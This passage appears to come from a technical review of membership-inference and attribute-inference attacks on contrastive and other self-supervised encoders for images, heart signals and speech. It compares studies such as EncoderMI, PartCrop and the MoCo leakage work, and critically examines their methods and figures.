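Part of that relationship is arithmetic. If an attacker calls a picture a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, the attacker's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is one half plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. That is 83.9% for the supervised model and about 62.5% for the contrastive one. The neural-network attack beat this rule by nine percentage points on the supervised model but did no better on the contrastive model. So the attack could use little in the contrastive model's predictions beyond the fact that they were less accurate on new pictures. These average accuracies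 don't show how many members an attacker could identify with very few false positives.

He and Zhang attribute the smaller gap to the constantly changing views, since only the linear layer trains on the unaltered images. Consistent with this, the losses of members and non-members on CIFAR10 differed more for the supervised model than for the contrastive one.

He and Zhang also discuss an apparent counterexample. Song and colleagues had found that some defenses against adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, make membership attacks more successful, even though these defenses also train on altered copies. He and Zhang argue that these copies are so close to the originals that the model learns the originals more exactly, whereas SimCLR's crops and colour changes look very different from them. If they are right, the protection depends on how severe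 the alterations are, so it may not extend to a contrastive method that alters its pictures only lightly.

### What else differed between the models

The two kinds of model differed in more than their loss, and each of the other differences could also have affected the membership results.

| | Contrastive models | Supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Encoder pretrained on 100,000 extra pictures | From scratch |
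| Pictures used to train the encoder | Cropped, recoloured and blurred views | No alterations reported |
| Part of the model trained on labels | One linear layer | The whole network |

The extra pretraining probably mattered most on STL10, where the contrastive encoder made 100 passes over a dataset about 30 times the size of the target's training set before training on any members. The supervised network trained only on 3,250 images. More data usually reduces overfitting, which He and Zhang say drives the attacks. A fairer test would start the supervised network from the same pretrained weights or drop the pretraining. He and Zhang released their code, so another group could run both versions.

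According to *Membership-Doctor* (2022), ordinary classifiers, which use no contrastive loss, leaked less about membership when trained on randomly altered pictures, even if the attacker queried them with altered copies. He and Zhang don't mention altering the pictures for their supervised models, so some of the protection they credit to contrastive learning may come from the alterations, which supervised training can use too.

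Other work suggests that alterations hide membership from some attacks while exposing it to others. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), training CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,500 heavily altered pictures made attacks on the models' confidence less accurate, but it made an attack that checked whether the predicted class stayed the same across altered copies more accurate. A model trained on many versions of a picture can reveal that training by recognizing all of them. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to query a model with several copies. If the model was trained on altered copies, the best possible membership test considers a whole set of them, not just the original. He and Zhang tried something similar, averaging or joining the predictions for several views, but their attack did not get stronger. They suggest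 that a better way of combining the predictions might work.

The attacks also use only the linear layer's predictions, so they cannot separate memorization in the encoder from memorization in the layer. On CIFAR100 with MobileNetV2, the layer has 128,000 weights (1,280 embedding dimensions times 100 classes) and was trained on 15,000 unaltered pictures, so it could account for much of the leakage by itself. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) examined pretrained networks fine-tuned on a sensitive dataset and found that the share of members an attack identifies at a low false-positive rate falls as the number of examples per class rises. In He and Zhang's experiment, CIFAR100 had only 150 training pictures per class, against 1,500 for CIFAR10. Changing the number of training passes for the layer barely affected their attack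 results, but that would also happen if the layer fitted its pictures quickly.

An encoder could also remember pictures in ways that don't affect the class predictions. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) found that contrastive encoders for heart signals often leaked more membership information through their embeddings than through scores. The 62.5% therefore applies to a contrastive encoder with a classifier attached, and a company that releases the encoder alone cannot assume its risk is as low.

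### More attribute leakage from the embeddings

In the attribute tests, the attacker's classifier was a small neural network that took only the embeddings as input. A supervised model's embedding was its output just before the classification layer. He and Zhang trained the attacker's classifier on embeddings of the target model's training pictures but tested it on embeddings of pictures outside that training set, so the result measures input leakage rather than training-set leakage.

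On the face dataset UTKFace with ResNet-18, the attacker identified race correctly 70.1% of the time from contrastive embeddings and 42.2% of the time from supervised ones, while guessing would achieve 42.1%. On the three Places datasets, where the attribute was scene type, both kinds of embeddings leaked the attribute, and contrastive ones generally leaked more. The evidence about people is limited to race in UTKFace, because scene type is not a personal attribute.

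The attacker didn't need much data or a sophisticated network. Attacks on the contrastive models using 10% of the labelled embeddings (about 600 faces for UTKFace) mostly did better than attacks on the supervised models using all of them. Increasing the attacker's network from three layers to as many as six helped little or not at all. Among the contrastive encoders, ResNet-18 had the shortest embeddings and leaked the most. A longer embedding can in principle hold more information, but He and Zhang suspect that it is harder for a small attack network to decode. If so, longer embeddings scored lower because of the attacker's limits, and a better attacker might get more from them.

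The supervised model was trained only to distinguish men from women, which did little to make it retain race. The contrastive model was trained to tell every face from every other, and race helps with that. It classified gender almost as well as the supervised model, at 85.8% against 87.5%, so it retained nearly everything the gender task required as well as race. He and Zhang propose a defense called Talos, which trains the encoder to hide a chosen attribute.

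This makes the choice of supervised task important. If the labels had been race, the supervised embeddings would have revealed race by design. A supervised model trained on hundreds of varied categories would also have been more likely to keep other details than one trained on two. Because the experiment compares contrastive training only with supervised training on a narrow task, it doesn't support a general ranking of the two methods.

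### Overlearning in supervised models

A supervised model trained on a narrow task can still learn unrelated attributes. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained gender classifiers on UTKFace and used their last internal layer to predict race. The predictions were right 62.2% of the time, against 42.5% for guessing the most common group. They call this overlearning, which means that a model trained for one purpose learns to recognize things that are neither part of that purpose nor closely correlated with it. In UTKFace, gender and race are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

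Song and Shmatikov found that overlearning also extended to identity. They identified the right person 33.7% of the time from a gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 celebrities, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Their results also show that an encoder can reveal an attribute that never varied in its training data. When they trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races, they could still predict race about 61% to 62% of the time, whichever race the classifier was trained on.

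Song and Shmatikov's 62.2% is hard to reconcile with He and Zhang's 42.2%. Both come from supervised gender classifiers on the same collection, with nearly the same baseline, but the experiments differed in several ways. Song and Shmatikov trained a much smaller network on 80% of the faces, while He and Zhang trained ResNet-18 on 25%. More varied training data may produce more overlearning. In one of Song and Shmatikov's experiments, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

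Alternatively, He and Zhang's attack may have failed for reasons unrelated to the embeddings. An attack network that had learned nothing and always predicted the most common group would also score about 42%, so the result doesn't prove that the supervised embeddings contained no information about race. Compared with Song and Shmatikov's figure, the contrastive model's lead would shrink from 28 percentage points to 8. The two studies used different splits and networks, so 8 points is only approximate, but it suggests that 28 is too high as a general estimate.

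### Is attribute inference only imputation?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised a broader objection. They studied models trained on tables of hospital and census records, where the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer one missing value, such as ethnicity. Statisticians have long used imputation to fill such gaps from patterns in other people's data. If imputation works as well as the attack, access to the model has not helped the attacker.

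In one experiment, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000 in the model's training data. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, since that was the share of patients who were Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks by the number of complete records the attacker had from other patients. The black-box attack used the model's outputs, the white-box attack also examined its inner workings, and both included imputation.

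| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had plenty of data, access to the model added almost nothing to imputation. With little data, the white-box attack did much better than imputation because the model contained population patterns that the attacker lacked. The attack did not depend on the model having memorized the patients. Jayaraman and Evans took the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had found and imputation had missed, an average of 39, and retrained the model without them. About 23 were still exposed. Jayaraman and Evans call this distribution inference, as opposed to dataset inference, which exploits a person's presence in the training set. Withholding one's own record protects only against dataset inference.

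One reply is that imputation looks strong because researchers give it unrealistically good data. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) distinguish practical imputation from ideal imputation, in which the attacker's data matches the training set even within subgroups. On a standard set of census records, two attacks on the model were right about 70% of the time. Practical imputation did worse than either attack when the sensitive value appeared in 10% or 20% of the attacker's records, compared with 52% of the training records, however many records the attacker had.

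Kabir and colleagues also developed a way for attackers to find the groups whose attributes a model reveals most clearly. On the most exposed tenth of the records, one of their attacks was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for practical imputation. But ideal imputation reached 81.5%, so the attack's advantage over practical imputation came from population patterns the attacker didn't already have, which is consistent with Jayaraman and Evans's account.

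Other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by changing the test. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a baseline that runs the same attack on members of the training set and on non-members, so that any difference in precision reflects membership. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) covers artificial records generated from real ones. The tester randomizes the target's secret attribute before generating the artificial records, so population patterns don't help and an attacker who hasn't seen those records can only guess. This works for a column in a table, but it is hard to randomize the race of a face without changing the rest of the photograph.

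The imputation objection affects He and Zhang's result less than attacks on tables. Their test faces were not in the training set, so they never claimed to show dataset inference. Without the embedding, their attacker knows nothing about the person and can do no better than the 42.1% from guessing. Knowing the person's gender would hardly help, because gender correlates only weakly with race in UTKFace. The rise to 70.1% therefore came from each face's embedding.

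An attacker who already knew a person's name or birthplace might guess race correctly much more than 42.1% of the time without the embedding, so the embedding would add less. Jayaraman and Evans also warn that average accuracy can hide how an attack affects minorities, who often have the most to lose. He and Zhang's 70.1% is an average over five groups of unequal size, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack identifies members of the smaller ones.

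### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies bear on both of He and Zhang's findings, but none of those discussed here repeats their comparison after removing the differences between the models. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of MoCo and found that encoders with better features also leaked more to membership attacks, including some that use the embeddings directly. The paper compared only contrastive encoders, so its results don't show whether supervised models leak more. They do suggest that findings from one early contrastive method may not hold for its successors.

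Bajar and colleagues' brain-scan tests of attribute leakage used both contrastive encoders and a supervised encoder trained to outline structures in medical scans. Across all the encoders, they predicted patients' recorded sex with a balanced accuracy of up to 90.9% on one collection of scans and 95.5% on the other. These tests can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the supervised encoder was trained on scans of many organs and the contrastive ones on brain scans, and their networks and embedding lengths also differed.

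## Membership attacks on image encoders with known training sets

An encoder outputs vectors instead of class predictions, so an attacker who can query only the encoder needs a different kind of evidence about membership. Liu and Qu designed EncoderMI for this situation, and later studies proposed competing attacks. Most of the experiments used encoders that the researchers had trained themselves, so they knew which images were in the training set.

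### How EncoderMI works

EncoderMI tests for the trace of overfitting that Liu and Qu predicted, namely closer agreement between views of a training picture than between views of a new one. It has four steps:

1. The attacker collects 20,000 pictures and trains a shadow encoder on half of them.
2. For each of the 20,000 pictures, the attacker makes 10 randomly altered views, embeds them with the shadow encoder and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. Ten views form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
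3. The attacker trains a small classifier to decide from the 45 similarities whether the shadow encoder trained on the picture.
4. To test a picture, the attacker sends 10 views of it to the target encoder, calculates the 45 similarities and applies the classifier.

Liu and Qu tried three classifiers. A small neural network that receives the similarities sorted from highest to lowest was the most accurate in most tests. A simpler rule, which classifies a picture as a member if its average similarity exceeds a threshold, scored 86.6% on CIFAR10 against the network's 91.4%, so most of the evidence is in the average.

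Working with similarities also helps the rule transfer from the shadow encoder to the target. Two encoders trained separately can store the same information in different coordinates, so a rule based on one encoder's raw vectors may fail on the other's. Rotating all of an encoder's vectors together, for example, changes their coordinates but not their similarities. When Liu and Qu trained a classifier on the shadow encoder's raw vectors, its accuracy on the target was only 49.5% to 50.7%. They concluded that a single vector does not reveal overfitting, but mismatched coordinates could produce the same result.

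### Accuracy with more and less knowledge

The main targets were ResNet-18 encoders, each trained with the first version of MoCo for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 images from CIFAR10, STL10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. Each test used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

Accuracy varied only modestly across the eight kinds of attacker, which differed in whether they knew the target's data distribution, architecture and training algorithm. On CIFAR10, the sorted-similarity version of EncoderMI was 86.2% accurate when the attacker knew none of the three and 91.4% accurate when the attacker knew all of them. The least informed attacker trained a different architecture with SimCLR on a different collection of pictures. Accuracy ranged from 81.9% to 90.1% on STL10 and from 88.7% to 96.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, knowing the training algorithm helped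 most. Attackers who knew only that were 94.1% accurate, compared with 93.0% for those who knew only the data distribution and 89.1% for those who knew only the architecture.

The lower ends of these ranges are approximate. On a balanced test, accuracy can be calculated from precision and recall. For the best-informed attacker on CIFAR10, this gives 91.6%, close to the reported 91.4%, but for the least informed it gives about 88.5%, compared with the reported 86.2%.

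Four attacks adapted from work on classifiers scored between 47.3% and 55.1%. One of them queried a classifier built on the encoder but trained on other pictures, and its best score was 55.1%. This adds to the doubt over how much of the leakage in He and Zhang's experiments came from the encoder, since their classifier was trained on the members. A fifth attack compared a picture's central patch with the patches around it and scored 64.5% to 68.6%, probably because a patch resembles a cropped view.

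Two further results support the explanation that EncoderMI detects overfitting. As training continued, the average similarity between views rose for members and fell for non-members. Liu and Qu therefore tried stopping training early as a defense. The attack also became less accurate as the target's training set grew. Varying the shadow set from 5,000 to 25,000 images hardly changed the attack's accuracy.

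Training for 1,600 passes over 10,000 pictures makes overfitting much more likely. ImageNet has about 128 times as many pictures, so these accuracies are a poor guide to accuracy on encoders trained at that scale.

### PartCrop and unknown training methods

EncoderMI assumes that the target encoder was trained by matching views of the same image. But a company that sells access to an encoder may have used another self-supervised method, and may not disclose which. Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) propose an attack for this case, called PartCrop, in *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*. It relies on their observation that self-supervised encoders recognize parts of objects, such as a dog's muzzle, and respond to them more sharply in training pictures.

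PartCrop cuts 128 small patches from a picture, each covering 8% to 20% of the picture's area, and embeds them. It then compares each patch with the encoder's feature map of the whole picture, which has one vector for each region. This gives a profile of similarities for each patch, with a sharp peak if the encoder locates the patch precisely and a flatter shape if it doesn't. PartCrop describes each profile by two numbers, its distance from a flat profile and its distance from a randomly generated one. A small neural network uses the resulting 256 numbers to predict whether the picture was in the training set.

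Unlike EncoderMI, the attack needs a feature map, which an interface that returns only a finished embedding doesn't supply. In the main tests, the attacker also had half of the target's training images, a setup Zhu and colleagues chose to estimate the upper limit of the attack's performance. The table gives the range of accuracy over CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Tiny-ImageNet. MAE, which trains by filling in hidden parts of images, is not a contrastive method.

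| Encoder | EncoderMI | PartCrop |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 57.3–62.3% | 73.8–78.8% |
| DINO | 55.5–66.4% | 56.1–60.6% |
| MAE | 50.2–53.2% | 57.7–66.4% |

PartCrop's main advantage is that it works at least modestly on every type of encoder. EncoderMI did better against DINO on two of the three datasets. Combining them against DINO on CIFAR100 raised accuracy to 62.0%, from 60.6% for PartCrop alone, so the two attacks detect partly different effects of training.

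Altering the training images in more varied ways weakened both attacks. When Zhu and colleagues also blended pairs of pictures during training, PartCrop's accuracy against MoCo on CIFAR100 fell from 77.2% to 56.9%, and EncoderMI's fell from 57.3% to 52.8%. This supports He and Zhang's argument that varied views limit memorization, although PartCrop was still more accurate than guessing.

### What a positive result is worth

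On the balanced CIFAR10 test, the best-informed EncoderMI attacker found 93.5% of members, and 90.1% of the images it flagged were members. These figures imply that it also flagged about 10.3% of non-members.

Suppose that an attacker checks a million pictures, of which one in 1,000 is a member. EncoderMI would flag 935 of the 1,000 members and about 102,600 of the other 999,000 pictures. Only 0.9% of the flagged pictures would be members. That is nine times the base rate of 0.1%, but a flag would still be very weak evidence against any particular model owner.

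For half of its positive predictions to be correct, the attack would have to flag fewer than one non-member in 1,000 while still finding as many members. A stricter threshold would probably not achieve this. Liu and Qu report that precision declines only slightly as recall rises to about 90%, so lowering recall would raise precision only a little.

One of PartCrop's less accurate results would be more useful in the same search. Zhu and colleagues trained the attack on a MoCo encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet, then applied it to one trained on CIFAR10. Accuracy in this test was only 62.9%, but 99.84% of the flagged pictures were members, and the attack found 25.9% of all members. In the million-picture search, it would flag 259 members and roughly 400 non-members, so about 39% of the flagged pictures would be members.

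That estimate depends on very few errors. If the test used all 5,000 non-members set aside for it, the attack wrongly flagged two, and the true error rate could be three or four times higher. The attacker also couldn't have known in advance that the rule would be so strict. When Zhu and colleagues trained the rule on CIFAR10 and applied it to Tiny-ImageNet, it flagged 99.7% of members but also about 92% of non-members.

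Someone who owns a whole dataset can get much stronger evidence by combining the weak signals from many pictures. Suppose members' average similarity is 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members'. The best threshold would then classify single pictures correctly only 54% of the time. But the difference between the averages of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would be about 4.5 times its standard error, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

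In *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) test whether someone trained an encoder on a particular public dataset. They measure how closely the encoder's embeddings of different views of one picture agree, and how little the similarity between two different pictures changes when both are altered. They compare the results for the public dataset with those for a private dataset that the encoder was not trained on.

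A difference could also arise because the public pictures are easier to match. Xie and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison on a shadow encoder trained without the public dataset, and test whether the difference is larger for the suspect encoder. They report results significant well beyond the usual 5% level with SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam (a related method without negatives), MoCo-v3 and DINO. For ImageNet they needed only 0.1% of the training set, or about 1,280 pictures. The test lets a dataset owner check whether an encoder was trained on their dataset, but it doesn't establish whether the encoder was trained on a particular person's photograph.

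### Three generations of MoCo

Sun and colleagues asked whether improvements in contrastive training increase membership leakage. They trained three versions of MoCo for 2,000 passes over 20,000 images. MoCo-v2 uses stronger image augmentations and replaces the single layer after the main network with a two-layer projection head. MoCo-v3 has a more elaborate head and takes its negatives from the current batch instead of a stored dictionary.

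They measured feature quality by predicting a picture's class from the 20 nearest training pictures. To measure leakage, they compared three existing attacks, EncoderMI, SD-MI and Fe-MI. SD-MI comes from work on recognizing the same person in different camera images and uses the distances between a picture's vector and those of 2,000 reference pictures. Fe-MI gives the vector itself to a classifier. All three were trained on 2,000 pictures known to be in the target's training set and 2,000 known not to be.

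The table shows CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

| Network and version | Feature quality | EncoderMI | SD-MI | Fe-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18, v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small, v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
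| ViT-Small, v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small, v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 65.8% | 78.8% |

Fe-MI succeeded against MoCo-v3, which shows that a single vector can reveal membership. Unlike Liu and Qu's raw-vector attack, Fe-MI was trained on vectors from the target encoder itself, so it avoided mismatched coordinates. The encoder's training method also matters, because Fe-MI did no better than guessing against MoCo-v1.

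Sun and colleagues also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They don't give its unit, but the values must be percentages. Random guesses that flag 0.1% of non-members also flag about 0.1% of members, and attacks that do no better than guessing score about 0.1 on this measure. Some values for ResNet-50, a larger network, also exceed 1, which is impossible for a fraction. The best value for the encoders in the table is 0.382%, for Fe-MI against ViT-Small with MoCo-v3. At that rate, the attack would find fewer than four in 1,000 members, only about four times as many as guessing.

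Even this figure is probably not a measurement at a strict threshold. All 18 values for these encoders equal 0.1 × precision / (1 − precision), to within 0.001. For example, Fe-MI had a precision of 0.792 against ViT-Small, for which the formula gives 0.381. An evaluation program would produce this pattern if it received only yes-or-no answers and drew a straight line from zero to the attack's single result. In that case the figures restate precision, and we can't tell from them whether the attacks can identify some members with near certainty.

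### An attack based on vector length

Sun and colleagues noticed that in a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo-v2, non-members had longer embeddings on average than members throughout training. The contrastive loss compares only the directions of embeddings, so it doesn't directly explain the difference, and Sun and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

The LpLA attack needs a few known members and some non-members, which can be pictures made of random pixels. It calculates the length of each picture's embedding vector, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and fits one bell curve to the members' lengths and another to the non-members'. It classifies a new picture as a member if its vector's length is more likely under the members' curve. If members' vectors had an average length of 10 and non-members' 12, both with a standard deviation of 1, the dividing line would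 be 11 and the attack would be right about 84% of the time.

With ResNet-50, LpLA performed at chance against MoCo-v1 on all three datasets. Its accuracy was 72.3% to 76.9% against MoCo-v2 and 90.7% to 98.2% against MoCo-v3, similar to the other attacks. It needs one query per picture, while EncoderMI needs 10, and it held up best when Sun and colleagues restricted the number of queries. A provider therefore can't rule out membership attacks just by stopping customers from submitting many views of the same picture.

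Sun and colleagues also tested LpLA on the official MoCo-v2 encoder, which its developers trained on ImageNet, and reported accuracies of 68.1% to 77.9% depending on the definition of length. The members came from ImageNet, but the non-members came from CIFAR-100, whose pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so the attack may have just told the two datasets apart. A fair test would use ImageNet pictures held out of training as the non-members.

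### Two incompatible results for MoCo-v1

EncoderMI was right 91.4% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v1 in Liu and Qu's study, but only 50.0% of the time in the study by Sun and colleagues. Both used the official MoCo code. The set-ups differed as follows:

| | Liu and Qu | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 |
| Training pictures | 10,000 | 20,000 |
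| Passes | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Dictionary of negatives | Default size (65,536) | 16,384 |
| Vector that the attack reads | The one that enters the loss | The one before the final layer |
| Attacker's training data | 20,000 pictures and a shadow encoder | 4,000 pictures with known membership in the target |

The dataset does not explain the gap. With ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues also got 49.4% on CIFAR-10, and they got 50.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, where Liu and Qu had reached 96.5%. The later study's encoders were trained for more passes, which should have helped the attack by increasing overfitting. The later attacker also had 4,000 real members of the target's training set to learn from. Liu and Qu used 20,000 pictures, but a single threshold on the average similarity already gave 86.6% in their study, and estimating one threshold doesn't take many examples.

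The larger training set could explain part of the fall, because Liu and Qu found that accuracy declines as the set grows, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. When Zhu and colleagues trained a MoCo ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, EncoderMI still scored 60.8%. The comparison is imperfect because their attacker knew half of the members and the official code they used covers both MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2. Sun and colleagues also reported a score of 74.7% against MoCo-v3 with 20,000 images.

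The effect of dictionary size is harder to predict, and neither study varied it. A dictionary of 65,536 vectors holds six or seven entries for each of 10,000 pictures, so other views of the same picture serve as negatives. The loss then pushes apart some views that it should bring together, which ought to reduce their agreement and weaken EncoderMI. But a larger dictionary also makes matching harder, which may lead the encoder to memorize fine details.

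The choice of vector is a more plausible cause. According to Liu and Qu, EncoderMI used the same vector that the loss compares, so training had directly increased the agreement that the attack measures. Sun and colleagues used the vector one layer earlier. The final layer can discard differences between views, so two views may agree after it but not before it. This can't fully explain how much encoders leak, though, because MoCo-v3 has more layers between the embedding and the loss and still leaked more.

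A mistake in the later version of EncoderMI seems unlikely, since the same attack worked well against MoCo-v3 and three other attacks also failed against MoCo-v1. The cause is probably how the MoCo-v1 encoders were trained or which vector the attacks used. Someone could check this by training one encoder on 10,000 pictures, running EncoderMI on both vectors, and repeating the test with 20,000 pictures. Until then, neither 91.4% nor 50.0% is a reliable estimate for MoCo-v1 in general.

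### Do better features leak more?

Sun and colleagues conclude that encoders with better features usually leak more about membership. In their results, both feature quality and leakage increase from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v3, but the steps in between don't fit the claim well. With ResNet-18, feature quality stayed at about 52% from MoCo-v2 to MoCo-v3, while EncoderMI's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 74.7%. With ViT-Small, feature quality rose by nine percentage points from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v2, but no attack on the MoCo-v2 encoder exceeded 51.5% accuracy.

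Leakage can increase even as feature quality falls. Zhu and colleagues trained DINO on CIFAR100 for 800 and for 1,600 passes. The longer training reduced the accuracy of a classifier using the features from 57.1% to 47.0%, while PartCrop's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1% to 60.6%. Overfitting could explain both changes, since it can harm predictions on new data while leaving more evidence about the training set.

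Network size may explain part of the association between better features and more accurate membership attacks. Sun and colleagues found that replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, or ViT-Small with the larger ViT-Base, improved both the features and the attacks' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that PartCrop generally became more accurate as the encoder grew. A larger network has more capacity both to learn general features and to memorize pictures, so the better features may not cause the leakage.

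The amount of training data has a less consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues trained encoders on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet. PartCrop became more accurate against MoCo as the training set grew, contrary to Liu and Qu's result for EncoderMI. Its accuracy rose and then fell against DINO, and fell against MAE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MoCo has to distinguish more pictures as the set grows and so becomes more sensitive to their parts.

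Undertraining could also explain the MoCo result. The encoders all used the same training settings. If those included the number of passes, an encoder trained on 1% of the pictures received only about 1% as many updates as one trained on all of them, and it may not have trained long enough to memorize much. Undertraining is less likely for Liu and Qu's small encoders, which trained for 1,600 passes.

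The attack on MoCo almost stopped working with still more training data. PartCrop identified membership correctly 66.0% of the time for the encoder trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, but 51.4% of the time for one trained on an expanded collection of about 13 million. The encoder may still have strongly memorized some images, but finding them would require results for individual images or the true-positive rate at a strict threshold.

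## Membership tests on speech, medical signals, motion data and graphs

The attacks on image encoders test for record-level membership, meaning whether one picture was in the training set. With heart recordings or voices, the damaging fact is often that a person took part at all, whichever of their recordings the developer used. Person-level membership can be easier to detect because an attacker can combine many weak signals from one person, but it is harder to test fairly because the non-members must resemble the members in everything except taking part. In a social network, the sensitive fact may be a relationship, such as a friendship between two users.

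### Heart recordings

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* compares two contrastive methods, SimCLR and TS2Vec, with two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden stretches of the signal. TS2Vec matches views of a signal at several time scales. The SimCLR encoder and one masked autoencoder (MAE-CNN) use convolutional networks, while the other masked autoencoder uses a transformer. The researchers trained each encoder on five public collections of recordings, one collection at a time.

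To reach a verdict on a patient, the attacker cuts the patient's recording into 10-second windows that start every 5 seconds and sends up to 2,000 of them to the encoder. If the windows are consecutive, that is nearly three hours of heartbeats. The study tried three attacks:

- **Score-only:** the attacker gets one number per window and averages the patient's 50 highest. For contrastive encoders the number is the similarity between two altered copies of the window, the same signal that EncoderMI uses. For masked autoencoders it is the accuracy with which the model fills in hidden parts.
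- **Learned:** a small neural network judges the patient from the average, spread, maximum and 90th percentile of the window scores.
- **Embedding:** the attacker averages the patient's embeddings into one vector and measures its distance to the five nearest vectors of known members.

The researchers set each threshold using data from separate patients, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. In the table of the embedding attack's results, the first number is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The second number is the share of members the attack identifies at the 1% threshold.

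| Training collection | SimCLR | TS2Vec | MAE-CNN | MAE-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.75; 57% | 0.61; 29% |
| CHFDB | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.71; 43% | 0.55; 14% |
| LTDB | 0.75; 67% | 0.68; 33% | 0.52; 0% | 0.51; 0% |
| MITDB | 0.68; 35% | 0.66; 30% | 0.55; 17% | 0.54; 13% |
| SHAREE | 0.69; 26% | 0.68; 28% | 0.58; 15% | 0.52; 6% |

Contrastive embeddings leaked more on every collection. Results from the score-only attack were more mixed. On CHFDB it identified 60% of members for MAE-CNN and 25% for SimCLR, while on SHAREE it identified 14% for SimCLR and none for the other three encoders. The learned attack did not reliably do better than the score-only attack. For MAE-CNN on BUTQDB, its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for the score-only attack, perhaps because the attacker had so few patients to learn from.

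The perfect scores also come from very few patients. The other detection rates for BUTQDB and CHFDB in the embedding test are all multiples of 1/7 (0.571 is 4/7, for example), so 100% probably means seven patients out of seven. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The 1% false-positive rate is just as uncertain, because the study used about as many non-members as members, and seven people are far too few to measure a rate of 1%.

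The SHAREE rates are consistent with a test on 69 members. The attack found 18 of them with SimCLR, 10 with MAE-CNN and 4 with MAE-Transformer. Chance could explain the difference between 18 and 10, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between 18 and 4.

### Patients or datasets?

The researchers in the ECG study drew all their non-members from collections other than the one used for training. They did this because developers often train on nearly every patient in a collection, which leaves nobody to serve as a non-member. But the collections differ in equipment and patients' conditions. Their original sampling rates ranged from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second, and converting them all to 250 can leave traces that a network detects. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may contribute to their results.

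The embedding attack is especially vulnerable to this problem because it tests whether a patient's vector lies close to those of known members, who all come from the training collection. The attack could score well even on an encoder that had never trained on any of these patients, if the encoder's vectors differed according to each collection's equipment. Running the attack on an untrained encoder would show how much of the score comes from such differences, but the study doesn't report this control. Dataset differences don't guarantee a high score, though. SHAREE had the lowest original sampling rate, and no attack on it exceeded an AUC of 0.69.

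The researchers argue that detecting that a hospital or cohort was involved is itself a privacy risk, which is true if, for example, everyone in the cohort has heart failure. But an attack that recognizes the cohort would probably also flag a patient of the same hospital who never took part. To test for individual participation, someone could train a model on half the patients in SHAREE, the largest collection, and use the other half as non-members.

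### Utterances and speakers

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Tseng, Kao and Lee, 2022) tested both record-level and person-level membership on four published speech models. Two of them, wav2vec 2.0 and CPC, are contrastive. Of the other two, HuBERT matches its vectors to the centres of clusters of similar sounds, and TERA reconstructs altered audio.

A speech encoder returns one vector for each short slice of a recording, or utterance. The basic attack on a single utterance averages the distances between these vectors and flags the utterance if the average is high. To judge a speaker, the attack first averages each utterance's vectors into one, then flags the speaker if the resulting vectors are very similar.

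An improved attack replaces these formulas with a neural network and needs no known members. The attacker takes recordings that the encoder wasn't trained on, labels those with the highest basic scores "seen" and those with the lowest "unseen", and trains the network on these invented labels.

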